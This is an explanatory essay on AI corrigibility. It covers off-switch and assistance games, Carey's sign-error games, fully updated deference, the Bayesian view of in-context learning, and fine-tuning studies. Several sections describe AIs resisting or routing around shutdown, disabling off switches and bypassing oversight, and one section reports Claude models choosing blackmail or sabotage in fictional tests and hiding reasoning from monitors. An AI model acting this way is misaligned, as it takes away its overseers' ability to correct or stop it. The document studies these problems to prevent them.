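An AI can treat a person's wishes as unknown and learn about them by conditioning, just as Ana learned about her coin. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI act in the same world and share one *reward function*, which scores outcomes by how much the person values them. Only the person knows this function. The AI has a prior over possible reward functions, takes the person's behaviour as evidence, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. An older name for assistance games is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

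Assistance games usually can't be solved exactly, because the AI has to plan for everything it might later learn. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, also from 2025, as the first approach that scales. AssistanceZero helps effectively in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A hypothesis set that large can still leave out what a particular person wants, and then the AI can't learn it however long it watches that person.

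### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small assistance game to work out when an AI would let someone switch it off. Suppose an AI has found a holiday for Hana. It can book the holiday without asking her. It can show her the plan and wait for her to either approve it or switch the AI off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

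The AI assigns a 70% probability to the holiday being worth 10 to Hana and a 30% probability to its being worth −20. Booking at once has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$. If the AI waits, Hana approves the holiday if it is good and switches the AI off if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. The AI therefore does better by leaving the decision to her.

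In general, let $U$ be the plan's unknown value to the person. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{E[\max(U,0)],\; E[\max(-U,0)]\big\}.$$

For the holiday, the two terms are 7 and 6, so $\Delta$ is 6. $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

The proof assumes that Hana switches the AI off exactly when the plan is bad for her, so the AI learns something from her choice. If she pressed the button at random, waiting could never beat the better of booking and switching itself off. The table shows what happens if she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time and the AI knows this.

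| AI's probability that the plan is bad | Book at once | Wait, Hana never errs | Wait, Hana errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With this error rate, the AI waits only if it puts the probability that its plan is bad above 1/19, or about 5%. Similarly, if interrupting Hana lowers the payoff by 0.5, an AI that is 99% sure of its plan books without asking, even if she never errs.

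Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied people who err mainly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the AI's uncertainty and the person's mistakes. Sometimes the AI is right not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. In a version from *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an AI facing an imperfectly rational person keeps its off switch only if the AI is uncertain.

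Making the AI as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The AI also needs an estimate of how often the person errs, since a sensible person might press the button because the plan is bad, while a confused person might press it even though the plan is good. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that nobody can infer both a person's goals and their rationality from behaviour without further assumptions.

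In the table's last row, the AI gives zero probability to the plan being bad. If Hana presses the button, the AI can only conclude that she has made a mistake. If it also assumes that she never errs, it has given her action zero probability, so conditioning on that action is undefined.

### When the AI's model lacks something the person cares about

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a longer game. In each round a person orders an action, and the AI either follows the order or does something else. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features. The AI knows the features but not the weights, which it learns from the orders. The person usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

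If the AI's model is right, it can do better than an AI that follows every order, because it learns to overrule mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues proved that the ideal learner never does worse on average than the obedient AI, and that the two behave identically only if the person never errs. In the long run, the learner follows an order only if the ordered action is best.

They then simulated AIs with the wrong list of features. Each round had ten possible actions, and the person's reward depended on ten features. AIs whose lists lacked some of these features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than an AI that simply followed orders. AIs with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the right list, and they eventually reached the best possible performance. An AI can learn that an irrelevant feature has zero weight, but leaving a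 feature off the list permanently fixes its weight at zero.

This can make orders useless. Suppose an AI that controls the heating in Hana's home considers only two hypotheses: that she likes it as warm as possible, or as cool as possible. Under the first, the high setting is worth 1, medium 0 and low −1. Under the second, these values are reversed. The AI gives the first hypothesis a probability of 60%, so it chooses the high setting, which has the highest expected value, 0.2.

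Hana actually wants the medium setting, and she orders it every day. The AI treats each order as a mistake that is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds never change. After a thousand orders for medium, the AI still gives "as warm as possible" a probability of 60% and still chooses high. An AI that simply followed orders would have chosen medium from the first day.

Milli and colleagues proposed a test for missing features. An AI that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, within a generous limit on their size, will refuse the first order it receives only if no possible weights would make that action the best. The designers can therefore have the AI obey every order for a trial period and check whether it would have refused each one had it come first. If it would have refused many, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should go on obeying. With a trial of ten orders,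 this AI outperformed the ordinary learner when features were missing and did as well when none were. The test would also detect the heating problem, since neither of the AI's hypotheses makes medium the best setting.

Carey pointed out that this check works only if the rest of the AI's model is correct. Suppose the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The AI will predict the person's orders perfectly and pass the test. If it then carries out the bad action every time, the losses can grow without limit. If the good action was shutting down, the AI will ignore every instruction to shut down.

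### Carey's games

Carey's main examples concern an error in the reward function itself. At the start of the first game, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. The AI knows the odds and learns more about $\theta$ from the person's order.

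But in 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. The faulty AI's reward function values the risky action at 2 or 54, and its prior gives no probability to an error in that function. Both values are above 1, so the AI takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The table shows the results if the person always orders the better action.

| AI's reward function | $\theta$ | Probability | AI's action | Value to the person | Contribution |
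|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Safe | 1 | 0.45 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 | 0.10 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | Risky | −50 | −2.50 |

The total is −1.05. No other way of giving orders makes it positive, because even a gain of 2 in all the other cases would contribute only 1.9. Carey chose these numbers to make the point. The same game would be worth playing if the loss were below 29. The example shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how often.

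Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it. Suppose the person can order a shutdown, which is worth 0, after the AI has set out on the risky path but before the harm occurs. The faulty AI expects carrying on to be worth at least 2, so it ignores the order.

Carey proposes hard-coding the shutdown, so that the AI stops when told to, regardless of what it expects to gain by continuing. The person can then order the safe action at the start, and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path anyway. A working AI follows the first order and earns 1, while a faulty AI disobeys it and is switched off, earning 0. The expected value is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$.

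The repair fails if the AI can reach the same outcome by a route on which the button doesn't work. A faulty AI takes that route to avoid being stopped, and the 5% of cases with a loss of 50 return. Carey considered two ways of removing the incentive:

- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty AI now stops when told to, but the working AI prefers shutting down to doing its job, so the game is worth 0.
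- **A reward equal to what the AI would have expected from carrying on.** This is a simple version of *utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. It works if avoiding the button costs the AI something. But if avoiding it brings even a slight gain, perhaps because the AI can put the button's hardware to another use, the AI avoids it.

This doesn't contradict the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues, because both assume that the AI's posterior over rewards is correct. The faulty AI gives zero probability to the risky action being worth −50. The person's orders can only move probability between 2 and 54, both of which favour the risky action. The AI is in the same position as Fay and Gus, who could learn only which of two false biases fitted their coin better.

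Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module that engineers can verify, and that it should work even if the AI's prior and reward function are wrong. The AI would also need a reason not to remove the mechanism. An assistance game provides such a reason only if the designers got the prior right, but the mechanism is meant to protect against their getting it wrong.

### A prior that is too small for a short game

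The AI can also fail to correct itself when it gives the truth a positive probability but has little time to learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The next block can go on top or at the side if the person wants an L, but it has to go at the side if the person wants the other shape.

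The robot assumes that the person builds as if working alone and has no preference between equally good moves. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if the person wants the other shape, so seeing one doubles the robot's odds on that shape. If the robot began with more than two thirds of its probability on the L, it still considers the L more likely and completes it. A block on top would also lead it to build the L, so a person who wants the other shape has no move that prevents the mistake, even if the robot initially gave that shape a probability of nearly one third.

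To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that people choose moves partly to inform it. The robot then expects someone who wants an L to put the block on top, because that is the clearer signal, so if the person puts it at the side, the robot infers that they want the other shape. They prove that in one class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in a single step. But the robot still updates by Bayes' rule, so no move can convey a goal to which it assigns a prior probability of zero.

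### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty makes an AI defer only while it has something to learn from deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the off switch is the AI's only source of information. If the AI had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this problem *fully updated deference*.

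Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI with three hypotheses about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. That rules out the first hypothesis and leaves the other two equally likely. Suppose people left to themselves would achieve 60% of the best possible outcome under either one.

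| What the AI does | Expected share of the best outcome |
|---|---|
| Makes red paperclips | 50% |
| Makes half of each | 50% |
| Lets the programmer switch it off | 60% |
| Prevents the shutdown, finds out which they want, then makes it | nearly 100% |

The AI prefers shutdown to the first two options, which is the usual argument for making it uncertain about what its overseer wants. But it prefers the fourth option to shutdown. It can resist shutdown before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will know enough later.

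In this example the AI has also excluded what people want, so its resistance is disastrous. But even an AI whose prior includes the truth loses its reason to defer once it has learned the person's reward function. It then learns nothing from a shutdown order, and if people sometimes give such orders by mistake, it does better by ignoring them. Its refusal might do little harm, since it would be serving the person's wishes, but the person may not be able to tell this AI from one that has become equally certain of something false.

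Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors, objected that continuing to observe is itself an action people might want to stop, so an AI that is unsure whether they would allow it should ask. He also argued that if the AI is certain of a terrible goal, its designers must have given every better goal a prior of zero. Finally, he argued that even if the prior excludes the exact truth, it may include a reward function so close that maximising it gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far better than they would manage alone.

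Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops gathering evidence when more isn't worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that by then, any learning rule people now know how to write would have converged on values far from human ones. If a rule did converge on the right values, the AI would be good but still not corrigible, since it would resist any attempt to edit the rule.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that people can't correct. Russell's 99.9% reply is sound if the prior includes a hypothesis close enough to the truth, much as a learner can do well with a bias of 0.5999 when the true bias is 0.6. But the hypothesis that best fits people's behaviour may still lead to outcomes that are not close to the best, as the pump's owner found with a model that had the right failure rate. On the narrower question of shutdown, Yudkowsky's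 argument seems right, because it assumes only that the AI can learn by other means and expects people to do worse than it would.

### Private information

A correct prior and a perfectly rational person are still not enough if the AI and the person know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the person and the AI can't tell each other what they know. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

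| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. They do better if the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, for an average of $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. The AI therefore acts without asking half the time, although both want the same thing.

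Garber and colleagues show that an AI can defer less to a better-informed person. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks before running code if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the AI runs one type of code without asking and asks only about the other. The person can then infer from being asked which type the AI has, and knowing the full number makes that inference useful. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3.

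If the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But an AI that can send only limited information may defer less than one that can send none. Bypassing the person raises the expected value in these games, so the AI isn't harming anyone on average. Still, an AI can avoid oversight without any error in its prior, and sharing the person's goals doesn't guarantee corrigibility.

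### Proposals that don't rely on uncertainty

Some recent proposals try to make an AI corrigible without requiring it to have the right beliefs about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts from almost any goal and changes how the AI earns reward. Suppose an AI has to cross a grid to reach a target. It may receive a shutdown request on the direct path, but a detour takes it past a button that blocks such requests. The direct path is worth 10 to the AI if it refuses any request and 5 if it accepts requests, while the detour is worth 9. If the designers forbid refusals, the AI takes the detour.

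Hudson instead lets the AI refuse without penalty, but rewards it in advance with the value its route would have had if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Going directly and accepting now gives a reward of 10 plus the bonus, while the detour gives at most 9 plus the bonus. The AI's only objective is this immediate reward, so it has no incentive to protect its future. Hudson proves that the method does not reduce performance under stated conditions. In tests with language models, a prompt based on the method greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to stop a monitor from shutting them down.

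An AI with Carey's sign error would still pursue the wrong goal under this scheme, but it would accept a shutdown. The method works only if the AI loses at least a little by blocking requests. It would still fail in Carey's case where avoiding the button brings a slight gain, because the AI would then get a higher reward for avoiding it.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi proposes giving an AI five separate utilities. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The AI maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one.

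Suppose the weights are 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which lowers the AI's weighted total by 16. The most it could gain is 8 from truthfulness, 3 from caution and 2 from the task, or 13 in total. So it waits for approval, however sure it is that its plan is good. This holds even if the AI has private information or the task utility has a sign error.

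Nayebi proves this for a single round and extends it to utilities the AI has learned imperfectly, where the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the size of the errors. A corrigible AI can still do harm if its overseers approve bad plans, so a further result about human benefit assumes that the overseers switch the AI off whenever they should.

The theorem for many rounds applies only if the smallest safety margin, which is at most the fourth weight $\alpha_4$, exceeds $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\gamma$ is the value of a reward one round away relative to an immediate one, and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. The first four weights are each at least $\alpha_4$, so $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, and the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Such an AI values a reward two rounds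 away at most about 1.2% as much as an immediate one, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI that plans far ahead.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

The results for learned utilities also assume that the errors are small in every possible situation, including those that never came up in training. An AI that learned a wrong idea of what counts as disabling the switch could break this assumption. It would then give that idea the priority over its task that Nayebi meant for the right one.

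## Whether trained neural networks have anything like a zero prior

Unlike most of the learners so far, a neural network does not start with an explicit prior or update by conditioning. It is a large formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training changes the weights by *gradient descent*, in which a program repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word.

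A trained language model can also learn from its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, the model will often translate the next word on the list. In-context learning looks more like conditioning than training does, because the fixed weights could act as a prior while the prompt supplies the evidence.

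### Gradient descent and Cleo's coin

Cleo was certain that her coin lands heads 40% of the time, and conditioning could never change her mind. A program that stores a single forecast of heads, $p$, and adjusts it by gradient descent doesn't get stuck in this way. If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the average log-likelihood per toss rises with $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{0.6}{p} - \frac{0.4}{1-p}.$$

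At $p = 0.4$ the rate is about 0.83, so training raises $p$ until it reaches 0.6, where the rate is zero. The program starts with all its probability on one hypothesis, but it can still reach the others in small steps.

Such a program's closest equivalent to a hypothesis set is the set of forecasts its weights can be set to produce. A program with only one adjustable number, $p$, can never learn to predict strict alternation. Large networks can represent far more, so for them the practical question is usually whether training will find the right setting. A language model's output step gives every possible next token a positive probability, rounding aside, but this guarantees little, since Cleo also gave every finite string a positive probability.

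Gradient descent can also be much slower than conditioning. Suppose a second program mixes the 40% and 60% coins, with a weight $w$ of one in a million on the 60% coin. Conditioning would need about 170 tosses, on average, to make the two coins equally probable. Gradient descent on the log-odds of $w$ would need about six million, if the program adds the slope of the log-likelihood to the log-odds after each toss. The 60% coin hardly affects the forecast while its weight is tiny, so the slope averages only about $0.17w$. Over a few thousand tosses, this program would be indistinguishable from one that had excluded the 60% coin.

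Whether a prior weight is small enough to be effectively zero therefore depends on the amount of data and on how the learner represents its hypotheses. Nobody can read this weight directly from a real network, so researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour.

### Networks trained on a known list of tasks

The inference is easiest when the experimenters know exactly which tasks a network has seen. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on regression tasks. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers. Each input is also a list of eight numbers, and the output is found by multiplying each input number by the corresponding hidden number, adding the results, and adding noise. After seeing up to 16 input-output pairs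 from one task, the network has to predict the output for a new input.

The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution and trained each network only on those tasks, with fresh inputs and noise every time. They then tested each network on new tasks from the same distribution and compared it with two Bayesian methods. The first gives equal prior probability to each training task and zero to everything else. The second, *ridge regression*, uses the normal distribution as its prior, so every task is in its support.

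Suppose there is one hidden number to estimate, its only values in training were 1 and −1, the noise has variance 0.25, and every example in the prompt has input 1 and output 0.2. After one example, the first method estimates the hidden number at 0.66 and ridge regression estimates it at 0.16. After five, the estimates are 0.999 and 0.19. With more examples, the first method puts more probability on a wrong answer, as one would expect from Berk's theorem.

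The networks' behaviour depended on how many tasks they had trained on:

| Training tasks | Performance on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | Poor, like the method that allows only the training tasks |
| 1,024 | Better than that method, worse than ridge regression |
| 32,768 | As good as ridge regression |

A network trained on few tasks acted as if it had a prior of zero on everything outside its training set. Networks trained on many tasks solved tasks they had never seen, although their training did not reward this. The first Bayesian method has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so a perfectly trained network would have matched it. The networks trained on many tasks had a slightly higher error.

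More examples per task moved a network towards the method that allows only the training tasks when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of hidden numbers per task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks evenly would grow exponentially.

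Imprecise memory of the training tasks does not seem to explain the networks' performance. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each training task in the first method's prior with a small cloud of similar tasks. The networks still did better than the modified method, even when the researchers chose the cloud size that gave it the best results on new tasks.

Ridge regression is a Bayesian method, although the paper's title calls this learning "non-Bayesian". The result shows that a network's effective prior can differ from the list of tasks in its training data. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior over tasks concentrates on the true one, provided the training distribution gives that task positive weight. But the theorem describes a perfectly trained network, and networks that fall short of this in certain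 ways can succeed on tasks with zero weight.

### When networks go beyond their training tasks

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They trained transformers on regression, classification, and predicting draws from urns with unknown proportions of coloured balls. In all three settings, the networks' predictions were close to those of either a "memorizing" predictor, whose prior covers only the training tasks, or a "generalizing" predictor, whose prior is the distribution those tasks came from.

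They then described training as Bayesian learning about which predictor to use. The memorizing predictor is favored for its lower error on the training data but penalized for its complexity, because it has to store every task. They fitted a formula with three adjustable constants to some training conditions, and it predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly in others. This account fits the earlier finding by Raventós and colleagues that *weight decay*, a training penalty on large weights, lowers the threshold.

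The account also implies that the ability to solve new tasks can disappear. A small advantage in accuracy adds up as training continues and can outweigh a fixed penalty for complexity. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one. Further training on the same data in effect removed possibilities that the networks had allowed before. The time this change took grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

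*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the same sequence in a simplified model of text. Learning the specific training tasks leaves an excess error of roughly k/2n, where k is the number of parameters in the process that generated the data and n is the number of training tokens. More tasks mean more parameters, so the general solution does better for longer before the specialised one overtakes it.

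This leaves open whether the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is permanent. They trained a smaller network for two million steps, four times as long as usual, and it did not return to memorizing above its threshold. They took this as a sign of a real difference in how the networks learn. But if the time to specialize grows as quickly as the later work suggests, two million steps might have been too few to see the return.

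In these experiments, the training tasks covered the same region as the new ones. A harder test leaves out a whole region during training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats tasks as points on a sphere and trains networks only on those within a certain angle of one pole. The networks began to solve tasks near the opposite pole once that angle reached about 120 degrees, whatever the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the points within that angle cover three quarters of the sphere. Networks trained on a smaller range learned a solution that failed outside it.

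*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a related result for tasks drawn from several low-dimensional subspaces. If the training tasks are diverse enough, the learner can handle regions that had zero probability density in training. Experiments with GPT-2, an early language model, agreed with the theory.

All these tasks share a simple form, which the network can learn from any large sample and apply elsewhere. Networks trained only on linear relationships might still fail on a curved one. The numbers are also hard to apply to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues note, nobody knows how to divide a huge body of text into tasks and count them. Even for regression, the threshold depends on the network. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a simplified transformer whose threshold is only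 about one training task per dimension, and finds that this threshold does not depend on which tasks the test uses.

### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian at all

A network's forecasts can match a Bayesian's without revealing its prior, because different priors can lead to the same forecast. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered the prior of a transformer trained on sequences of coin tosses, with each sequence's bias drawn from a uniform distribution. They had the transformer generate many long sequences from an empty prompt and recorded the proportion of heads in each. These proportions were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the network had learned the uniform prior.

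They then gave it 32 tosses with five heads and repeated the procedure. The proportions now closely followed Beta(6, 28), the exact Bayesian posterior. For networks trained on a limited list of tasks, the method again showed the shift from memorizing to generalizing as the list grew, and the later return to memorizing at intermediate sizes. The shift therefore appears in the range of tasks the network assigns probability to, as well as in its next forecast.

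Unlike these networks, ordinary language models were not trained on data drawn from a prior, so researchers look for a property that every Bayesian must have. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian's forecast is a martingale, meaning that the updated forecast, averaged over what might come next, equals the present one. After five heads in 32 tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 6/34, or 17.6%. A head would raise this to 20% and a tail would lower it to 17.1%, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is again 17.6%. If a model instead jumped to 50% after a head and stayed near 17% after a tail, its average would be about 23%, so no prior over the coin's bias could produce its forecasts.

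Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes used this property to test language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian? A Martingale Perspective* (2024). In three experiments, they found that the models violated it and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that the models are Bayesian on average but not in each particular case. One possible source of the violations is that transformers take in the position of every token, so the same tosses in a different order can produce a different forecast.

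The test is harder to run on networks that choose actions based on a record of earlier actions and rewards. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) explains that the test requires continuations drawn from the network's own forecasts of what will happen, which the standard design cannot supply. The paper introduces two modified designs that can.

If in-context learning only approximates conditioning, the theorem that a prior of zero stays zero doesn't strictly apply to it, but a network can still fail in a similar way. The networks trained on 64 regression tasks were only approximately Bayesian, and they couldn't solve a new task well from any prompt of 16 examples.

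### What fine-tuning can change

Developers first *pretrain* a language model on a large body of text, then *fine-tune* it on a smaller, targeted set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights again, so the model can in principle still learn anything the network can represent. But its behavior in situations the fine-tuning examples don't cover depends heavily on pretraining.

In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, proposed an account of training called the *persona selection model*. In this account, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and this mixture of characters acts as the prior. Fine-tuning then raises the weight of characters who would have given the desired answers and lowers the weight of the others. The account also allows fine-tuning to give a character new knowledge. No character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's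 format for operating software tools, so the model has to learn during fine-tuning that its assistant character knows it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) use similar language in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of why earlier Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests, for instance to avoid being shut down. They attribute this to the models' safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In unfamiliar settings, they argue, the models fell back on a "pretraining prior", perhaps formed by science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the name.

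They then fine-tuned an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different kinds of data. The table gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three fictional tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
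| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most informative about generalization because in that data a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, while in the tests the model itself has to act. The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and the model trained on it also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate of misbehaviour was 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

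Another experiment tried to change the prior more directly. Before fine-tuning on conversations, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In smaller models, the benefits of such documents lasted through *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards good answers.

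The constitution was new to these models, and they learned to recall its contents. Models that recalled it better also tended to behave better. This shows that fine-tuning can add information missing from pretraining, but it is weaker evidence that fine-tuning can add a wholly new concept. The constitution describes familiar ideas such as honesty in ordinary language, so a model could have understood it by combining concepts it already had.

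Training can also improve a model's test results without changing much else. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never used blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

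A later assessment from the same company is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, which selected the methods that worked best and used older models and a limited set of tests, but it is a reason not to treat those successes as typical. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised fine-tuning methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark they had not trained for. Public benchmarks already measured these problems, so it was possible to tell whether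 a fix had worked.

### Telling an exact zero from a very small weight

Fine-tuning can fail to generalize even when the model's prior doesn't exclude the intended idea, because the data may not distinguish that idea from a narrower one. Suppose every training example shows an assistant declining to commit blackmail. "Behave well" and "don't commit blackmail" predict these examples equally well, so a Bayesian's odds between them would not change, like Alice's and Bob's odds on the two explanations of Charlie's reports.

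Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this dependence on the starting point in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents describing different values, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models ended up with different values. For example, an assistant that learns to recommend trains over planes might be favouring low cost or low emissions, and the documents it was trained on earlier could determine which value it applies when asked about heating a house.

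Successful training is easier to interpret than failed training. If three million tokens of advice change how a model acts in a very different setting, the better behaviour must already have had some weight, and probably a fair amount. If a large and well-chosen set of examples has no effect, the network may be unable to represent the idea, or may give it too little weight for the examples to overcome. Doubling the data might produce a change, which would rule out an exact zero. If it doesn't, the weight could be zero or just smaller still, since a prior of one in a billion needs more evidence than one in a million. For developers with a fixed amount of data, an exact zero and a weight that small lead to the same model. The difference matters when they decide whether to collect more examples or change the network and its pretraining.

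## Whether an AI's first concept of corrigibility leaves room for the intended one

When makers want an AI to be corrigible, its first concept of corrigibility will probably differ from what they mean by the word, which is the *intended notion*. They hope to correct the difference through feedback and further training, and one argument holds that a roughly corrigible AI will help them do this. But if the AI's first concept excludes the intended notion as completely as Cleo's prior excluded the 60% coin, feedback could make the AI more certain of the wrong idea.

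### The basin of attraction

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the optimistic argument in *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017). An AI generally prefers to build other AIs that share its preferences, so if it has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, its successors will probably inherit the distortion. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may not know exactly what these are, but it can know that the overseer would like the AI's approximation of them to improve. AIs with many different starting errors would therefore move towards what the overseer wants. Christiano calls this range of starting points a "broad basin of attraction".

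He also thinks it is fairly easy to get into the basin. His proposed AI acts on the overseer's short-term preferences. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to, whereas the AI in the off-switch game defers because the press is evidence about the value of its plan. An AI doesn't need an accurate model of someone's values to predict that they would object to being lied to. Christiano adds that judging whether a given plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing a misleading plan, so an AI clever enough to deceive should also be able to predict the objection.

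Christiano expects the AI's model of human values to be misspecified, and thinks that in an assistance game even a slight error could turn the AI and its overseer into adversaries. He concedes that some small changes to a mind could also move it out of the basin. His claim that objections are easy to predict mostly concerns situations like those in training. He leaves other situations to methods such as adversarial training, in which researchers search for cases where the AI fails.

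Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that an AI trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences will become corrigible on its own. In *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), he proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Most goals give an AI a reason to protect them from change, but Harms argues that corrigibility is a useful goal that does not. An almost corrigible AI should therefore help people make it more corrigible, so its makers can gradually modify it until it is truly corrigible.

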